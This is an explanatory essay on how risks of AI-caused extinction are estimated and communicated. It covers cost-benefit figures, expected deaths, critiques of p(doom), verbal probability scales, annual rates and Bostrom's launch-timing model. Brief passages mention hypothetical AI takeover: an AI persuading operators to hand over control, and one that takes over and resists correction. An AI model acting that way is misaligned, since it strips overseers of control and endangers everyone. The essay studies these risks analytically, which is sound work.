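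Shulman and Thornley begin with Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together they come to about 17%, or 1.85% a decade if the risk stays constant. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which is at least five-ninths of a population of under 9 billion. Each American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, after allowing for those who die of something else first. They put this at about ten times the risk of dying in a car crash.

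The benefit of reducing the danger follows in four steps:

1. Suppose a package of measures cuts the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death falls by five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points.
2. Multiplied by 330 million people, this saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
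4. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cost less than $400 billion, so it passes the cost-benefit test. Each American would pay about $1,200 for a reduction in risk worth nearly $2,000. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. With inputs they consider more realistic (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

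The weak point is the assumption that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by imagining many versions of the world, varied in proportion to our uncertainty, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand. This is a judgement that no experiment could confirm, though it seems modest. On their most cautious inputs, the package stops being worth $400 billion if the true cut is below about 0.06 points, which leaves little room for error. With the higher value of life and lower discount rate, the cut could be as small as 0.025 points and the package would still be worth that much.

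The case for the AI spending alone is stronger. Most of the money would go on pandemic defences, and Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. With the cautious inputs, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. A critic could accept the arithmetic but argue that research grants do nothing, or that the measures most likely to work, such as slowing AI development, would cost far more.

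Counting years of life instead of lives, as health economists often do, brings the benefit closer to the cost. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, the same cut is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a figure American analysts often use for medical treatment, the package as a whole would cost more than it is worth on the cautious inputs, although Shulman and Thornley think many of its parts would still be worth their cost. This method gives more weight to a young person's death than to an old person's, as does the comparison by age above.

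Economists also disagree about whether the standard value of a life holds for very small risks. People do not pay for safety in proportion to the probability, and the American judge Richard Posner used a lower value of life for very unlikely disasters. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the fear that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth, instead multiplied a standard $5 million per life by the world's population, which made the accelerators look like a very bad bargain. This dispute matters less for Shulman and Thornley's argument, because a cut in risk of 0.055 percentage points is only about five times the 1 in 10,000 that economists often use when they ask people what safety is worth.

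### The benefits of AI are personal too

Someone who thinks about AI only in terms of their own survival should also count the chance that it keeps them alive. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill worried that people who cared only about the present generation might learn how much aligned AI could do for them, judge the risk small by comparison, and want to speed up AI. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* uses a simple model of its pseudonymous author's future, which gives a 35% chance of dying from advanced AI and a 43% chance of surviving it and living to see ageing solved. Those odds alarm some readers and attract others. An 80-year-old has more reason than a 30-year-old to take the gamble, since the 80-year-old would probably die during a ten-year wait for safer AI.

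Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study the same trade-off for humanity as a whole, modelling a planner who weighs the wealth that advanced AI could produce against the chance that it ends the human race. With realistic aversion to risk, the planner would give up a great deal of wealth to reduce even a low probability of extinction, and might prefer not to build the technology if some risk remains. That preference reverses only if extra wealth keeps adding to people's wellbeing without limit, and even then the planner would give up a great deal for safety. So large possible gains do not by themselves defeat the case for caution, but a person making a selfish choice would need to know what they stand to gain as well as their chance of dying.

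### What a personal figure leaves out

The main objection to stating personal risk comes from people who think extinction is much worse than the sum of the deaths. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, while the other war would end human history. He expected most people to disagree. The two wars are almost the same in terms of personal risk. If each had a 10% chance of happening, a person's chance of dying would be 9.9% in one case and 10% in the other.

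In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's claim about what most people believe. They asked participants to rank, from best to worst, no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction *uniquely bad*. Other groups saw altered versions of the question.

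| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad, British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die, no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a far better world | 77% | 67% |

Every increase was statistically significant except the American one for sterility. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and neglect the future unless something draws their attention to it. The zebra and sterility versions support this, because they reduce the immediate suffering without mentioning the future. The reminder is weaker evidence, since it stated that humanity could recover from one disaster and not from the other, and some participants may just have followed that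 cue. Replacing 99% with 80% probably also made extinction look worse by comparison. Measured in deaths, the gap between zero and 80% is four times the gap between 80% and 100%, but with Parfit's numbers the first gap would be 99 times the second.

People who work on or care most about extinction answer differently. Among 28 participants who named reducing existential risk as their top cause and gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. Such people write much of what the public reads about AI risk, so they could easily misjudge which part of it frightens others. On this evidence, Alexander was right that a personal statement is closer to how most people already think. But many people seem to agree, once they think about it, that such a statement is incomplete. In the surveys reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of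 human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the reasons people endorsed most strongly for regarding extinction as bad included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die.

One response is to treat extinction as infinitely bad. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that permanent harm is infinite, so any probability of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit, and cost-benefit analysis no longer works. This takes Parfit's point seriously, but it doesn't help in choosing between two dangers. A 1 in 10 chance of extinction and a 1 in 10 billion chance would both be infinitely bad, so a government could not tell which to deal with first.

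### Expected deaths and large numbers

Expected deaths lie between the personal figure and Parfit's view, because they reflect the scale of the loss but count only people who are alive. The British mathematician Timothy Gowers used them in October 2026 to explain why he had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) estimated that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be "over eight million". He evidently meant 0.1 percentage points, since 1 in 1,000 of about 8.3 billion people is about 8.3 million. Cutting a 10% risk by 0.1% of its value would lower it by only 0.01 percentage points and save about 830,000 lives in expectation.

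The eight million expected lives are an average, and no single outcome involves saving eight million people. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the mathematicians' work makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and in the remaining case it saves everyone. In the same post, Gowers also put the risk in personal terms. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his baby grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it.

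Very small probabilities make the method harder to trust. *Why I am not a longtermist* (2022) argues that estimates of events decades away are good to a factor of ten at best, and compares such calculations to writing down three significant digits from an instrument accurate to one. Alexander similarly considered a one-in-a-million cut in the risk. It works out to 7,000 lives, which an effective charity could save for $30 million, but he doubted that anyone could calculate a number that low. A cut of 1 in 1,000 is more realistic, but it is still a guess.

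Limits based on expected deaths can also be so strict that no one could show they had met them. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper on collider experiments, uses expected deaths to argue that the chance of catastrophe should be far below 1 in 10^15 a year. With today's population, even a 1 in 10^15 chance means one expected death in about 120,000 years. The paper concedes that a cost-benefit analysis might find this requirement too strict.

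Large numbers of deaths also move people less than you might expect. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, call this *psychophysical numbing* and compare it to a candle that is obvious in a dark room but invisible in sunlight. In one experiment, they asked 162 students whether a small country should send a water-purifying plane to Rwandan refugee camps. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. Participants chose to send it 93% of the time when the camp held 11,000 refugees, and 59% of the time when it held 250,000.

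In another experiment, 165 students decided how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. Most of them required a treatment to save more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The students who gave the same number for every disease had a median of 100.

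Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues did not study extinction, but their results suggest how people might respond to Gowers's figure. Eight million is an enormous number on its own, but it is only about a tenth of one per cent of the 8.3 billion people at risk, much like the small share of a large camp that one plane could help. An advocate who gives both numbers may make the eight million less impressive. Slovic returned to the finding in *Valuing life* in 2024, describing how a life that people would protect vigorously on its own loses value when it is one of many in danger. Olivola, in an article for the British Academy, suggests that people judge a death toll against others they have come across. Most disasters kill few people, so the difference between 5 and 50 deaths stands out, while the difference between two very large tolls does not.

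Presenting the numbers differently can reduce the effect. When students in the disease experiment saw all three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save, most chose the one that saved the most. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also describe an earlier study of war deaths, in which doubling the toll raised people's ratings of a war's severity by only about a quarter. When the researchers gave the same losses as deaths per day, the ratings rose almost in proportion to the deaths.

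Teaching people to calculate expected value does not seem to be enough to make them give extinction a higher priority. Coleman and colleagues gave some of their 568 participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, with worked examples and practice questions, and told them to apply it to extinction. The trained group gave extinction no higher priority against issues such as healthcare and education than the untrained group did. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, against 12% in the untrained group. Both groups thought the chance would have to be about 20% before prevention became society's highest priority, so the training left more people thinking the chance was too low for that, 77% against 61%.

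## The case for giving no number at all

Annual rates, personal risks and expected deaths are all calculated from a probability. Some critics think nobody can supply one for AI extinction, and that a guess converted into better units is still a guess. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make this case most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence, but they think people have stopped asking when the subject is AI.

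They object to governments using such forecasts to justify restrictions, but don't mind researchers making forecasts or companies using them privately. In their view, a state that restricts what people may do, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, owes those people a justification. A forecaster's 10% doesn't provide one unless the forecaster can explain it to a sceptic. The critics know of only three ways to do that.

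### Induction, deduction and judgement

Most risk estimates are *inductive*, meaning they come from past cases. An insurer works out a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the *reference class*. Choosing the class takes judgement, but for car accidents Narayanan and Kapoor think a different choice might move the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Reference classes are harder to choose for political events, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered forecasting tournaments, has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, belongs to wider classes such as failed negotiations or forced currency conversions. For human extinction from AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these bears on the main uncertainties, which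 are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

A *deductive* estimate comes from a model of how something works. Astronomers can make one for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. A model of AI extinction would have to cover technological progress and how governments respond to it, and nobody has a theory of either that compares with physics. Some researchers estimate how much computing a human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain, but even a correct estimate would not show who would be in control.

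That leaves *subjective* probability, the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events. But they argue that the judgement needs some inductive or deductive basis to be worth anything, and that calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or below. The reasons the forecasters wrote down were mostly speculation, for example that an AI might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control, or look for its resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Such estimates are also unstable. In an experiment described in a later section, changing the answer format alone shifted the public's figures by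 about six orders of magnitude.

### Track records

A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate can still point to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record on ordinary events is almost no evidence of accuracy on rare ones. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that being 95% confident of seeing the difference in the scores would take around a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule. Under the more familiar *Brier score*, which averages the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), it would take around a trillion.

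Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions hides the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. No ordinary tournament has anywhere near 100,000 questions, but 1,000 is conceivable, at least for AI systems that can answer questions all day.

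Tetlock is now involved in a project of roughly this kind, which the economist and columnist Harford (2026) describes in *The problem with P(doom)*. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand deaths up to 10% of the world's population. Anyone can check the forecasts of smaller losses within a few years. The forecasters put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. A good record on the small losses would be some evidence for the forecast of the large one, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about reference classes would still apply, because a system that predicts the cost of cyberattacks well may be unable to forecast the risks of superintelligence.

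They also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high, because people who expect AI to change the world become AI researchers and people who worry about extinction take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule adds to the bias. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for something that then happens, but almost no penalty to a figure that is slightly too high. They leave aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the people asking for restrictions must prove their case.

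Officials then misread the numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that is about a thousand times higher than any estimate they would call optimistic, and conclude that experts turn vague fears into percentages, which politicians turn back into vague feelings. But they could see how much they disagreed with Khan only because she had given a number.

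### Hubinger's 10%

Hubinger's post of September 2026 brought the argument to a much larger audience. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, wrote that the 10% makes Hubinger sound as if he knows something the rest of us don't. Gold, an AI infrastructure engineer, made the same objection in more detail. He argued that a percentage from an alignment science lead sounds like an expert's estimate based on data. During COVID, epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biology, but nobody has observed an AI extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold accepts that technical people can use such probabilities among themselves to compare and update their beliefs, but he wants them to warn the public without giving a number.

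Gold adds that Hubinger left college only in 2019. This is a weaker point, because if there are no experts on AI extinction, a longer career wouldn't have made Hubinger one. Geoffrey Hinton has worked on neural networks for decades and is no more confident. In a BBC interview that Harford quotes, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

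Dropping the 10% would have satisfied Gold but not Cantrill (2026), who objected in *The contagion of fear* to the claim as well as the figure. As a first-year student, he and some friends ran into a packed computer lab the week before finals and shouted that a virus was spreading. People pulled out cables and lost their work, and some did not believe the pranksters when they confessed. Cantrill, who now builds computers, concludes that experts hold the public's trust and that fear spreads faster than any later correction. He translates Hubinger's figure into a chance of more than 10% that a newborn will be killed by AI before reaching middle school. Scott Alexander would put it that way to make people take the risk seriously, but Cantrill does so to show how much evidence the claim needs. He also thinks the claim is wrong, because engineering requires physical work that robots cannot yet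 do and do not seem likely to master in time.

Harford doubts that even an accurate number would help much. He retells a story about a mainframe computer maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast may have been right, but the planners had not considered that the power might end up in laptops and game consoles.

### Acting on rough probabilities

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks people who demand well-founded numbers misunderstand how risk is managed. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals apply this rule when they treat many patients for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else. Criminal courts apply it in the other direction,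 letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In each case somebody has to decide using rough probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In 1986 engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Their managers overruled them after pressure from NASA, and seven people died. NASA's management told the inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100. The engineers had no large trial to base their figure on, but it was much more accurate, since NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions. For AI, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

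One objection to Price's rule is that anybody could use it to block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, and Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Price answers that the problem doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". But Narayanan and Kapoor think those probabilities have no basis. The rule is a good reply to somebody who dismisses the danger, since a confident dismissal also needs evidence, but it gives no reason to believe the probability is 10% rather than 0.1%.

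The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Price puts it on those who would set the risk aside, because if they are wrong, everyone could die. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want restrictions, because restrictions limit people's freedom and, they think, are likely to increase the risk. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident of that when they consider the whole subject so uncertain. They advise governments to choose policies that fit a range of estimates and help "even if the risk is negligible", and the same reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. This advice is the weakest part of their case. A government that accepts only measures worth having if the risk is negligible will reject every measure worth having only if the risk is high, so in practice it will act as if the risk were low.

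Some people act because they are uncertain about the risk. Gowers was less worried than the founder of the mathematicians' safety institute, but he agreed to advise it because the stakes were so high and he did not know how worried he ought to be.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Very low estimates have a problem of their own, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) set out in *Probing the Improbable*. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability only on the assumption that its argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

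P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Together these add a one in a million chance of catastrophe, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. Flaws of this kind do occur. A collider at Brookhaven in New York had run for five years before two researchers noticed that its safety analysis had ignored a bias in the evidence, which arises because only people on a surviving planet can observe its survival. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

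The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of AI extinction by 2030 at one in a million. If there were a 1% chance that they were wrong and the AI experts' 0.02% was right, the combined figure would be three times as high, unless they had already allowed for such errors. The formula changes moderate estimates less. In Ord and colleagues' example, 10% becomes 10.001%. But that assumes the argument behind the estimate is almost certainly sound, which is hardly true of AI. If there is an even chance that the reasoning behind a 10% estimate is wrong, and the risk would then be 1%, the estimate falls to 5.5%. So the formula counts against confident estimates near 0% or 100%, including zero itself.

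### What words lose

Describing a risk in words instead of numbers can cause misunderstandings too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this as encouragement, but the general who wrote it meant the chances were not too good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, which measures how much vague language reduces forecasting accuracy.

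One study used 764,448 forecasts that 1,718 people made on 288 questions between 2011 and 2013, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. It rounded each forecast to the middle of a category, as if the forecaster had used words instead of a number, and recalculated the Brier scores. With two categories, roughly what analysts convey by writing "we judge", the scores were 29% worse on average. With three, for low, moderate and high confidence, they were more than 10% worse. With seven, they were only 1–2% worse, though the best forecasters' scores worsened much more.

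This is good evidence against vague language on questions like those, but it does not show that the same holds for extinction. People made the forecasts an average of 72 days before the answer was known, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data cannot test long-range predictions. Their results for unlikely events give even less support to a precise p(doom). The newest official scale defines "remote" as 1–5%, and rounding all the forecasts in that range to its midpoint did not reduce accuracy and improved many of them, because the forecasters had been overconfident. Most of the tournament's estimates of AI extinction fall in that range or below it.

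Numbers can be useful even when they are inaccurate, because they expose disagreement. In 2011 the CIA told President Obama there was a "strong possibility" that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad. When Obama pressed for figures, one official said 95% and the deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. Morell said the agency's mistakes about Iraqi weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama still wondered whether the percentages disguised the uncertainty.

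Readers also disagree about what words such as "likely" mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns a probability range to each of its terms. When David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probabilities the terms conveyed, the answers often didn't match those ranges, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. People took terms for high probabilities to mean lower ones than the IPCC intended, and terms for low probabilities to mean higher ones. Showing them the official table helped only slightly. Official scales also differ, with "likely" meaning 66–100% to the IPCC and 60–90% to NATO (*Dimensions of uncertainty communication*).

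Probability words cause the same difficulty in medicine. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pools 24 studies, in which people took "rare" to mean 10% on average, with wide variation. European drug leaflets use the word for side effects that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. According to *Verbal probabilities*, interpretations also depend on how severe the outcome is, so "unlikely" may mean something different for extinction than for rain. Organisations often choose words over numbers to avoid an appearance of rigour, but readers then supply their own numbers, which the organisations never learn.

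### Giving a range and its basis

A speaker can admit uncertainty and still give figures, although many experts fear that this would reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read news-style texts on subjects such as climate change and immigration, some of which expressed uncertainty in words or as a numerical range. The numerical ranges had only a minor effect on trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) ran a survey experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

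Older studies of environmental health risks gave more mixed results. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews one in which about a third of participants thought a government that discussed a range seemed less competent. All these ranges were for quantities that people had measured or could measure. A range for AI extinction that runs from 0.25% to 12% might strike readers as honest or as an admission that nobody knows, and none of these experiments tested which.

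Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that experts who give a probability should explain where it came from. Most probabilities people see, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from an established procedure, so people assume that an AI researcher's does too. You would be angry with a financial adviser who gave your portfolio a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admitted to having guessed. Valentine suggests that experts say that there are no good models, that researchers disagree about the basic assumptions, and that the figure is what the expert would say if forced to choose. Experts could also quote a survey and include the spread of its answers.

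Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think forecasters should publish the process and evidence behind each estimate. Hubinger's view, stated this way, might read: "Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036. This is a personal judgement and does not come from a statistical model. In a 2022 tournament, half of the AI experts gave figures between 0.25% and 12% for extinction by 2100, and most superforecasters gave less than 1%." The statement would also need to include his reasons, so that people could dispute them. A personal range alone is less informative. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put his p(doom) between 10% and 25%, which shows how unsure he is but not how many of his peers would disagree.

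The main drawback is length, because people quote the number and drop the rest. Hubinger labelled his figure with "I personally think", but Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, reported that he had "confidently declared" it. Shendruk moved the end of Hubinger's decade forward to 2030.

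## When a figure can be converted from one unit to another

Even when a forecaster publishes a probability with its date and basis, readers may need to convert it into another unit. An engineer may want the annual rate, and a parent may want the chance over a child's lifetime. The formula for a constant annual rate gives both, but the results are exact only if the danger is the same every year. The LEAP forecasts show how inaccurate the formula can be, because the panel gave probabilities for three dates.

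### Annual rates in the LEAP forecasts

Assuming rapid AI progress, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe of 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The survey closed in June 2026, about 74.5 years before the end of 2100. A constant risk of about 0.14% a year, or 1 in 700, would produce a 10% chance over that time.

The 2050 figure gives a different answer. A 5% chance of catastrophe over the first 24.5 years is about 0.21% a year. For the years after 2050, dividing the chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe (90%) by the chance of reaching 2050 without one (95%) gives 94.7%. That leaves a 5.3% chance of catastrophe over those fifty years, or about 0.11% a year. The table shows the same calculation for the 2030 figure and the slow scenario.

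| Median expert | Even spread to 2100 | To the end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid AI progress | 0.14% a year | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Slow AI progress | 0.027% a year | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |

With slow progress, the annual rate more than doubles after 2030, then falls almost to where it began. Spreading the risk evenly therefore understates the present danger by more than a third in the rapid scenario and overstates it by half in the slow one.

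The first column of dates is the least reliable. If respondents took "by 2030" to mean the start of that year, the early rate in the rapid scenario would be 0.29% instead of 0.22%. An annual rate is also only approximate for an event that may itself take five years.

A more serious problem is that the median for each date may come from a different person. Imagine a panel of three:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
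|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.1% | 5% | 30% |
| Forecaster B | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Forecaster C | 4% | 8% | 9% |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These medians match LEAP's and suggest that the annual danger halves after 2050, but nobody on the imaginary panel expects this. A and B both expect the danger to grow, from 0.21% to 0.61% a year for A and from 0.08% to 0.17% for B.

It is safer to work out each person's annual rates first and then take the median. The institute did something similar to estimate AI's share of the total risk of global catastrophe. It divided each respondent's figure for AI by their figure for all causes, and the median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. It has not published annual rates calculated this way, so the ones above show only what the medians imply.

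### Steady, falling and one-off dangers

Most estimates are for a single date, so they don't show how the danger changes over time. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe over the next ten years, any of the four beliefs in the table would justify that figure.

| Belief about the danger | Risk this year | Risk in year ten, if no catastrophe has happened | Total over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
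| It is the same every year | 1.05% | 1.05% | 65% |
| It falls by a fifth every year as safeguards improve | 2.3% | 0.3% | 11% |
| It comes from one launch, in year seven | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| It comes from one launch, equally likely in any of the ten years | 1% | 1.1% | 10% |

The risk this year can be anything from zero to 2.3%. The steady danger and the launch with an unknown date both give about 1%, but the steady danger adds up to 65% over a century, while the launch risk stops at 10%. Someone who hears only "1% a year" cannot tell which the speaker has in mind. Hubinger, who worries more about future systems than existing ones, may have in mind a rate that starts small and climbs. Reversing the falling rate, for example, would give a risk of 0.3% this year and 2.3% in year ten, with the same ten-year total of 10%.

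When the rate changes, the chance of survival depends on the sum of the yearly rates, or the area under the curve if the rate is drawn as a graph:

Chance of survival = e^(−sum of the rates)

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this formula to show that humanity can survive indefinitely only if the rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough. If the rate is 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of that in the third and so on, the sum of the rates grows without limit. Catastrophe is then certain in the end, although the chance of it in the first thousand years is only about 7%. If the rate instead falls to a quarter of its first-year level in the second year, a ninth in the third and so on, the total chance of catastrophe never reaches 2%.

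Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect the annual rate to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should be willing to spend more on safety. Even if every new technology adds danger, the annual rate could rise and then fall. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

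Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress can raise the risk this year but lower the total risk, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage. An opponent of faster progress could then be right about the annual risk while a supporter is right about the total. They also point out limits to this argument. If safeguards improve on a fixed timetable, however fast the technology moves, speeding it up can make an avoidable catastrophe certain. And if introducing each technology carries a fixed risk, introducing them all sooner doesn't change the total risk.

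The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical that the rate will fall. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he lists focusing on cumulative risk, instead of the risk in each period, among the errors that inflate the value of preventing catastrophes. Even a 10% chance of lasting a million years requires the risk to average about 1 in 4,300 per century for that whole time, whereas Toby Ord estimates the risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6.

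### Launching later

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for someone with severe heart disease. The patient faces a large danger once, and can reduce it by waiting for a better surgeon, but may die while waiting. Bostrom rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because he thinks a steady danger is the wrong model.

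In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, the chance of catastrophe depends on the launch date. If p₀ is the chance of catastrophe from launching today, and safety research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, the chance from launching after t years is:

P(t) = p₀ × (1 − g)^t

With p₀ and g both at 20%, the risk from launching falls to 10% after about three years. A forecaster who expects a launch then would put the risk at 10%. The same forecaster could truthfully say that launching today would carry a 20% risk, and that the risk this year is zero because nobody will launch by then.

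Bostrom uses the model to find the best launch time for people alive today, leaving out future generations. He assumes that these people have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 by ending ageing. With both inputs at 20%, his formula gives a best wait of 3.2 years, with a risk of 9.8% at launch. If the risk today were 10%, the best wait would be only about five weeks. These answers depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the best wait would be eight years, with a risk of 3.4% at launch.

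A successful launch might not end the danger either. Growiec and Prettner allow for an AI that takes over with good aims and causes extinction later, for example because side effects build up unnoticed and it resists correction. In that case, an annual risk would follow the one-off danger at launch, and we could learn little about either from the ten-year figure.

### When nobody knows the rate

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows how dangerous AI is and that only the timing varies. In practice the rate is also uncertain, so each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the rate is low.

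Suppose a forecaster thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 2.2% risk every year. The ten-year total is again 10%, and the risk this year is 1.1%. If ten years pass safely, the forecaster should lower the probability of the dangerous case from 50% to 44%. After fifty safe years it should be about 25%, and the risk for the following year about 0.5%. These estimates fall because the forecaster has learned more, even though AI is as dangerous as before. The total risk over a century from today is 45%, compared with 65% for a known, constant rate with the same ten-year total.

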